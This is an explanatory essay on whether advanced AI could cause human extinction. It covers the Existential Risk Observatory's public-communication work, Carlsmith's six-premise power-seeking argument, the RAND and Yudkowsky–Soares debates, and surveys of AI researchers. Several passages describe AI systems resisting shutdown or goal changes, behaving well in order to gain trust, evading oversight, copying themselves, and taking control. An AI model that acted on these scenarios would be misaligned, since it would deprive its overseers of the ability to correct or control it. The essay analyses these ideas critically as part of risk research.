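# Human extinction risk from AI and the work of informing public debate about it

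## What extinction risk from AI means, and what informing the public is meant to achieve

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause the death of every human being. For a long time it was a speculative concern of academics. That changed in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the deep-learning methods behind today's AI, signed a short public statement with other eminent people in the field. They called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord counts the statement among the events that made the subject a major topic of global governance within 16 months.

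Many researchers remain unconvinced, some because they find the argument weak and others because they think the harms AI already causes should come first. A few non-profit organisations work to inform the general public about the risk, on the theory that a public that knows about it will help to lower it. One of these is the Existential Risk Observatory, a small foundation in Amsterdam. It is a useful case to follow because it published its plans and targets at the start and its results soon after.

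### Existential risk and extinction risk

Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. A person can get over a car theft, a country can recover from a recession, and humanity can live through a thinning ozone layer. A fatal crash is final for one person, and genocide can end a whole people. Existential risks are the dangers that are both global and final. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

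Bostrom does not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, or even a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, as an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy it, but Ord also names a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explained "potential" as all the futures that people could still bring about. Extinction leaves a single future in which humans make no more choices, while a permanent collapse or dystopia leaves a handful of poor futures.

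So an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, while an extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. Picture a world government that uses AI to watch everyone and that nobody can ever overthrow. Billions of people might live under it for thousands of years. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. (There is an odd case on the other side too. If humans gave way to digital successors who went on to fulfil humanity's potential, Ord would count them as our heirs, although no human would be left.)

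The difference matters in practice because the wider term depends on a theory of value. Whether everyone has died is a question of fact, but people disagree about what humanity's potential was, and so about whether it has been lost. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that, on Bostrom's account, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of what sort of future is best. This is good advice for newspaper writers, whatever they think of the philosophy, because readers can object to everyone dying without having a view about the next billion years. Ord also grants that the most obvious reasons to care lie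 in the present, with the people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck.

People also mix up the two terms when they cite estimates. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview, Ord gave his best-known figure, one in six, as the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from all sources, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Ord put the chance from AI at about one in ten, based on two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future.

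$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

Both figures include outcomes that some people could survive, such as a collapse or the loss of control over the future, so on Ord's own reckoning the chance of extinction is no higher than these figures and probably lower. Yet the figures are commonly mistaken for the chance of extinction. When London Futurists (2022) announced a webinar with the Observatory's director, it put the risk of "human extinction" this century at one in six and said that this thought had motivated the founders to start the organisation. Even the podcast's own list of topics describes the AI figure as an estimate of AI "causing human extinction".

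An estimate of extinction risk is a degree of belief, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the degree of belief that is reasonable given what people know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because nobody involved could rule it out then. A figure like one in six can therefore fall because people make the world safer or because they learn that it was safer than they feared. In 2024 Ord reviewed the estimates and found that none had moved far. On AI, he found many changes but no clear direction.

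### Superintelligence, misalignment, loss of control and nearer-term harms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A superintelligent system would outdo the best scientists, programmers, negotiators and generals, each at their own work. A chess program that beats the world champion is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This happens because the makers have let a means (more computing power) take the place of the end, not because the system is malicious.

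Real cases so far are much milder. In 2023 Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord calls the system badly misaligned, but adds that it was simulating a vengeful character and not really trying to get revenge on anybody. Microsoft then managed to reduce the behaviour. The chatbot did things its makers had not wanted, but they could still correct it, which is what separates misalignment from the next term.

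*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts an active form, in which AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, with a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. Suppose a country lets AI run its power grid, payments and air defences, and finds after ten years that nobody is left who could run them by hand. The country cannot switch the AI systems off, even though none of them has opposed human oversight and all of them may be doing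 what their makers asked.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even a permanent loss of control over AI will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. The result might instead be a dystopia, or a world in which humans no longer matter much. Anyone who argues that loss of control would kill everyone therefore also has to explain why it would lead to extinction rather than one of these other outcomes.

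*Nearer-term harms* are those that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as job loss, discrimination, disinformation and harm to children. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of an acquaintance and then demand money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent among the well-documented misuses. It is less clear how common or severe these misuses are, because systematic data remain limited. Still, they have victims, so people often object that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from nearer-term harms. This claim is called the *distraction hypothesis*.

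### How capable AI is in late 2026

Superintelligence looks less distant now than when Bostrom wrote about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a leading achievement of AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two independent groups confirmed the proof a day later, according to the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), which also reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems with AI since September. The work took about six weeks and fills some 17 million lines of code, which a computer can check step by step. The proof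 also bears on the question of control. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search at first but acknowledges that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, and that he does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof. AI has now gone beyond what the best humans had managed in one demanding field. But mathematics suits AI because software can verify every line, and a proof of this kind is no evidence of comparable skill at, say, running a company or a war.

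### The Existential Risk Observatory

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021. He had trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, and had come to think that existential risks were even more important than climate change. The other two board members were an entrepreneur and a communication expert from a Dutch publishing house, and the foundation funded itself at first. Barten introduced it that August in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (2021), a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

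The Existential Risk Observatory aimed "to reduce human extinction risks by informing the public debate". It argued that communication with a general audience was the neglected part of an already neglected field. Researchers understandably put their research first, and most people had never come across the concept of existential risk. The founders expected wider awareness to bring more talent, money and political priority to the problem. They knew of no other organisation that focused on telling the public about it, though they acknowledged that there were already books on existential risk, and articles in *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The New Yorker*.

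They also set a target that others could check. They aimed to raise the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context by at least 25% before the end of March 2022. They chose the Netherlands because they had contacts there, and hoped to copy the approach abroad once it had worked.

The Existential Risk Observatory reported success in a later post. Dutch national print media had carried seven articles about existential risk and AI in 2021 without its involvement. It had placed two more, both opinion pieces, in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*, which increased the total by 29%.

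The sum is right, but the numbers are small. With a base of seven articles, each extra one adds 14 percentage points, so publishing two was enough to meet the target. The base is what other people published in the same year, not an earlier year's total. The target also counted articles, which an organisation can write itself, rather than changes in readers' views or action by politicians. That seems a reasonable first goal for a handful of people with no outside funding. The result showed that Dutch editors would print such pieces, but it could not show that the risk had fallen.

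The wording also differs slightly, since the founding aim concerned human extinction while the yardstick counted mentions of the wider term "existential risk". The later post restates the aim as reducing existential risk. In practice, the Existential Risk Observatory has since narrowed its focus to AI. Barten now describes its work as reducing existential risk from AI through media work, events, research and policy advice. Since December 2022 it has also run surveys to find out how many people name AI unprompted when asked what could end humanity.

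Anyone deciding whether to do this kind of work, pay for it or argue against it faces three questions: whether the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction is sound, whether the risk deserves priority over the harms AI is already causing, and whether public debate can reduce that risk. The case for an organisation like the Observatory fails if the answer to the first or third is no. If only the second answer is no, the case holds, but other work has a stronger claim to money and attention. The founding post deals almost entirely with the third question and more or less assumes a yes to the other two. That is understandable in a post written for effective altruists, with whom the founders expected to have much in common, but a Dutch newspaper reader has no reason to share those assumptions.

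## Setting out the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction

Many people have warned that advanced AI could end humanity, but few have set out their reasons so that a reader can check each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents the argument in six premises. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It is a better version to debate than most because anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they think is false.

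The worry behind the premises is that humans have changed the planet more than any other species because of what their minds can do, so people should be very careful about building agents with better minds. Some people compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people have a good deal of say in how they build AI.

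The detailed argument is therefore about AI systems with particular properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence, because it only has to be the best at some things. The premises, with 2070 as the deadline, are roughly these:

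1. People will be able to build such systems at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do it.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over a trillion dollars in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
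6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 is a comparison, so it can be true even if alignment is possible. Suppose a company could build a safe system in five years, or it could spend one year building a system that passes every test but would seek power once it was running a bank. If a competitor is close behind, the company may well release the second system.

### How the total depends on each premise

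Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and then multiplied them:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

That is a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by this route by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The total is the product of the six numbers, so halving any one of them halves the total. The table shows how the total changes when people disagree about several of the numbers at once. Its last two columns use made-up numbers for a sceptic and a pessimist.

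| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Same, with premises 1 and 2 certain | A sceptic | A pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can be built | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | 65% | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
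| **Total** | **5%** | **10%** | **0.5%** | **62%** |

The sceptic and the pessimist agree almost entirely about whether people will build these systems and how bad it would be to lose power to them. Their final estimates still differ more than a hundredfold, mainly because they disagree about premises 3, 4 and 5.

The 5% figure itself is unreliable. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values that seemed reasonable to him, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The method may also underestimate the risk. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later numbers too low. They are also reluctant to give any premise 99%, so adding premises tends to push the total down. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if a power-seeking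 system escaped without anyone choosing to deploy it. On the other hand, Carlsmith admits that most of the people he discusses this with are already worried about it, which may push his estimate up.

### Whether people can and will build such systems

In 2021 a sceptic could reasonably doubt premise 1. That has become much harder. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of his industry's models in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that they are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. Premise 2 had its own doubt: perhaps collections of specialised tools would do most of the useful work, with no need for systems that plan. But companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It seems fair to put both premises close to 100%, which on its own doubles the 2021 total to about 10%. (They are not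 quite settled. According to Axios, AI would still have to get much better at planning over long periods without human help.)

A more technical objection is about how fast AI could improve. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, getting better at it each time, until it has left humans far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that this assumes an implausible kind of growth, because good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. The chip industry, for example, needs many times more researchers than it did in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Self-improving AI might run into the same problem, and it would also have to wait for experiments to run and chip factories to be built.

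One reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers, since copying a program is much faster than training a scientist. A better reply is that the six premises do not require an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on one than earlier writers did. Speed matters mainly for premise 5, because slow progress gives people time to notice failures and fix them. So if Thorstad is right, the risk is lower but still exists. The results of 2026 refute the looser objection that AI would get stuck below the level of human experts, but they cannot show by themselves that progress will feed on itself without slowing down, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

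Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raise a broader doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect what society lets AI do to lag decades behind what AI can do in a laboratory, as happened with electricity. They argue that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved itself on smaller jobs, where a system that took its instructions far too literally would fail.

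This is a strong objection to the cruder stories about runaway machines. Progress in mathematics does little to weaken it, because a proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it, whereas a hospital or a ministry has to change how it works before it can use a new system. The objection is weaker against a system that behaves well in small jobs because it has something to gain from being trusted with larger ones. Carlsmith points out that such a system might go on behaving well long after its release, until the advantages of misbehaving outweighed the risks, but he calls this a fairly specific pattern of behaviour and is unsure how common it would be.

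### Why systems with very different goals might seek power

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones because some things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win a sailing race both need money and need to stay alive. In the same way, an AI system with nearly any goal would have a reason to keep running, to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goal.

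The *orthogonality* thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nearly any level of ability could in principle go with nearly any goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but does not make it realize that winning would be nobler or that it ought to be reducing poverty instead.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, shows how the two theses work together in Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which people ask a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. By orthogonality, its intelligence does not make it drop such a silly goal. Although it bears humans no malice, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to get rid of them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

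The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligence would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The standard reply is that a system could know what people value without being moved by it, just as a fraudster can understand what victims care about without sharing their concerns. That reply is sound, but Carlsmith notes that orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible in principle, and that in practice high ability and certain goals could still tend to go together. Companies train their systems to be helpful rather than giving them goals at random, so the question is how well the training works.

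There are real grounds for concern here. It is hard to say exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Developers also select systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that produce the behaviour. But Carlsmith also thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that most companies will have good commercial reasons not to release dangerous systems, so he gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%.

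Thorstad separately objects to the power-seeking step, arguing that even if power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that most agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Nearly every student would find more money useful, but very few rob banks. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents tend to seek power, but Thorstad argues that their theorems do not show this for realistic systems. The best answer is that premise 4 does not require most systems to behave this way. With very many systems in use, some of them by careless people, a small share might be enough. Still, saying that some systems might disempower humanity is a weaker claim than saying that almost any goal would lead them to, and people who write for the public should be careful to make the weaker claim.

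In a thought experiment that Kasirzadeh traces to Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, someone asks an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without taking over anything. This small test counts against the idea that a system able to solve such a problem would automatically seize whatever resources it could. It does not refute instrumental convergence, which is about systems that pursue a goal without limit and could get away with taking more. This AI had a limited task, its company supplied its computing power, and a mathematician steered it at first.

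### Whether people could stop them

The gap between premise 4 and premise 5 is very large. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, would be terrible but far short of ending human power. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and thinks people might respond to them with recalls, new laws or international bans. People have held back from using technologies before. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists could probably have gone much further with human cloning than they have. He put premise 5 at 40% because such a response could still fail, especially if AI improved very quickly or if cautious companies kept falling behind reckless ones.

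Some critics think the danger is remote because people would have many chances to step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument and collects several versions of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid the threat of a malevolent, tamperproof computer by not building one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the machines off. Others argue that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips until robots ran the whole economy, so it would have good reason to keep humans alive.

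Swoboda and colleagues divide these checkpoints into those that come before a superintelligence exists and those that come after. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, break into military networks, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great harm. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023.

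Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. A system much better than humans at almost everything, including hacking and persuasion, would of course be hard to stop. The systems in the six premises may be much less capable than that, and a locked door or an off switch could help a great deal against them. Power stations and chip factories also take time to build, however clever the designer.

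Events have treated the parts of the checkpoints argument differently. AI still depends on people for its hardware, and Axios cites the finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's systems are not capable of causing a loss of control. Schmidt's confidence that people would notice has aged badly. Even the mathematician behind the Riemann proof does not yet fully understand it, and nobody can check a business plan or a military strategy the way a computer checks a proof. (Schmidt himself said in 2023 that AI poses an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people who misuse it.)

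### From losing power to everyone dying

If all six premises are true, humanity permanently loses power, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone survives. Swoboda and colleagues describe his scenarios as ultimately leading to extinction, but extinction requires a further step with its own probability. Someone who accepts the original 5% estimate and thinks a disempowered humanity has an even chance of dying out should put the probability of extinction by this route at about 2.5%.

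Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a study in 2025 of what would physically have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. He described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's initial hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They left aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

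They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, because there are too few warheads to ruin all the farmland. They considered a pandemic a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but industry can make other gases that trap far more heat, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

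Vermeer's team concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. They judged that meeting all four conditions would be very hard, but they could not rule it out.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that the study used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely kill everybody. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. By the same reasoning, an AI would only have to do enough damage to take control, or persuade enough people not to resist. After that, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

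This is a good point about the order of events. Listing ways to kill eight billion people who still control their own defences doesn't show much about what could happen to people who don't. But the Observatory adds the words "if desired", and a lot depends on them, because those in control may not kill everyone they could. The occupiers of the Netherlands, for example, could have killed far more people than they did.

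An AI that already had control might still cause human extinction. People might keep trying to take power back, which would give it a reason to kill them. Or it might be indifferent to preserving the food, water and air that humans need. If so, the first item on Vermeer's list, an objective of causing extinction, is too strict, because extinction could be a side effect. People have driven many species to extinction without having that as an objective. Whether an AI would be this indifferent depends on how training affects its goals, which the RAND study was not designed to determine.

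### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

This argument goes further than Carlsmith's six premises. It concerns extinction itself and treats it as the default outcome, whereas Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of uncertain steps and gets a modest number. But the claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. It includes no estimate of how likely that is, and its proponents believe that people can still prevent it. The argument also concerns more powerful systems than Carlsmith had in mind, which makes the later steps easier to defend.

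AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's reasoning. Engineers create a modern AI by starting with billions of random numbers and letting an automated process adjust them repeatedly until the system gives good answers. They do not design it piece by piece, and nobody can look at the numbers and say what the system wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares next draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Training an AI to please people might likewise leave it with an odd preference that happened to produce pleasing behaviour in training. Given more power, the AI might satisfy that preference in a way that has little to do with human welfare.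 They think very few of the preferences a system could end up with would keep humans safe in every situation.

They argue that people would lose the conflict that followed, but they do not claim to know how. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, because anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

The analogy with evolution supports the claim that training can go wrong, but gives little support to the claim that it almost always will. Evolution had no foresight and never tested organisms against a specification, whereas dog breeders had an aim and mostly got friendly dogs. A fair objection is that dogs never became more powerful than their breeders, and the worry is about what an AI system would do with options it never had in training. But that means we can't learn much about such a system from either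 dogs or early humans.

The comparison with chess also has a weakness. Stockfish wins from an equal position, but a good player who starts with an extra queen can beat it. In a real conflict, humans would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. No one knows how much intelligence it would take to overcome such a head start.

Reviewers have made related complaints. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book hides its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks the wealth of evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They have an interest here, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI. But the complaint has some force. A claim of near-certainty needs much better support than a claim of serious risk, and the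 book supports the final steps of its argument mainly with analogies. Progress in 2026 has made the prospect of someone building superintelligence more pressing, but it has added little support for the claim that everyone would then die.

### Routes that need no AI rebellion

In all the scenarios so far, an AI system acts against people's wishes, but someone who wanted to cause mass death could also use an obedient system to design a weapon. Swoboda and colleagues worry most about biological and chemical weapons. AI could make these deadlier and give many more people access to expert knowledge. Such misuse also removes one of the difficulties in the RAND study, because a human supplies the motive. But very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves and their own side, and anyone who did would still have to reach the last isolated communities. Misuse therefore seems more likely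 to cause a very large catastrophe than extinction.

According to what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, carelessness, malice and poor judgement lie behind every plausible AI disaster. There are already good reasons to reduce these failings, so perhaps we should concentrate on them and forget about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that "frailty" can cover any mistake. If building an uncontrollable system counts as a human failing, then preventing it means working out which systems would be uncontrollable, and that is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Their objection seems right to me as far as it goes, though the argument does give a sound reason to begin with measures that would help in any case, such as careful testing.

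AI can also raise the risk indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which Bucknall worked on as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that existing kinds of AI can make other dangers more likely. For instance, an AI arms race could make a war between great powers more likely, and such a war could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. This would require no new invention, but AI would be only one of several causes, so its share of the risk is very hard to estimate.

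*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose their influence because they are no longer needed. Economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work. A café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because they can do something useful. If AI does nearly all the work, most people lose that source of income. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a company that insists on human managers loses to competitors that don't.

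They call this process *gradual disempowerment*. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so solving the alignment problem in premise 3 would not be enough to prevent it. In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but no longer decide anything important. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live. Only the extreme version leads towards extinction, and it would happen only if people failed to use their remaining political power even to keep themselves fed.

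Kasirzadeh divides these routes into *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, years of disinformation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices have left people poor and distrustful. Then a cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

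One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread between regions. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover. She makes a reasonable case for a very deep collapse, but does not explain how the last few thousand people would die. Her scenario therefore supports the wider claim about existential risk better than the narrower one about extinction.

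Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both of these slower accounts are too passive. They describe many ways one harm makes another worse but hardly any ways people fight back, although strikes, protest movements and new laws have changed the course of earlier technologies. This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and organise, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. That is a reason resistance might fail, but they give no evidence that it would. Such resistance could include campaigns to inform the public about AI. Jedlička adds that the reaction could itself be dangerous, because expecting superintelligence might set off serious social conflict before anyone had built it.

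## Judging how likely extinction is from expert estimates and the behaviour of AI systems

Most people cannot work out for themselves how hard alignment will be, or whether humans could take back control from a capable AI system, but they can look at what well-informed people estimate and how AI systems have behaved so far. Newspapers often quote the estimates as "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. These estimates are worth knowing, but they are much less precise than the decimals make them look.

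### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in the previous year. In the autumn of 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

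The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Imagine five researchers who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The one in the middle says 5%, but one very worried person pulls the mean up to 16.2%:

$$\frac{0+1+5+10+65}{5} = 16.2$$

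The median describes a typical researcher's answer, while the mean gives everyone's answer equal weight, as you might if you had no idea whom to believe. A campaigner who quotes the mean of 16% is reporting a real result, but at least half of the researchers gave a figure less than a third as high.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a median of 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is higher than the median for all causes together, which is inconsistent because the total risk must be at least as large as the risk from any one cause. Since the versions were assigned at random, the likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to picture.

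The same survey contains a much bigger inconsistency. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Members of the public can be far less consistent than that. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was one in 15 million when they saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers overstate tiny probabilities in this way when they answer in percentages, because someone who means one in a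 million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so a critic may suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to people who were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher mean estimate, about 50%, from a sample that did select itself, people who came to a Harvard event on the subject and were surveyed before it began.

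A more important weakness here, which Grace concedes, is that the question covers both extinction and disempowerment. Some researchers' written comments suggest that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The survey never asked about extinction on its own, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction risk.

The survey is also old. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came three years after the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

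Newer polls do not show how likely extinction is either. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These ratings are not probabilities, and they concern a major risk, which could fall short of extinction.

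### Why experts disagree

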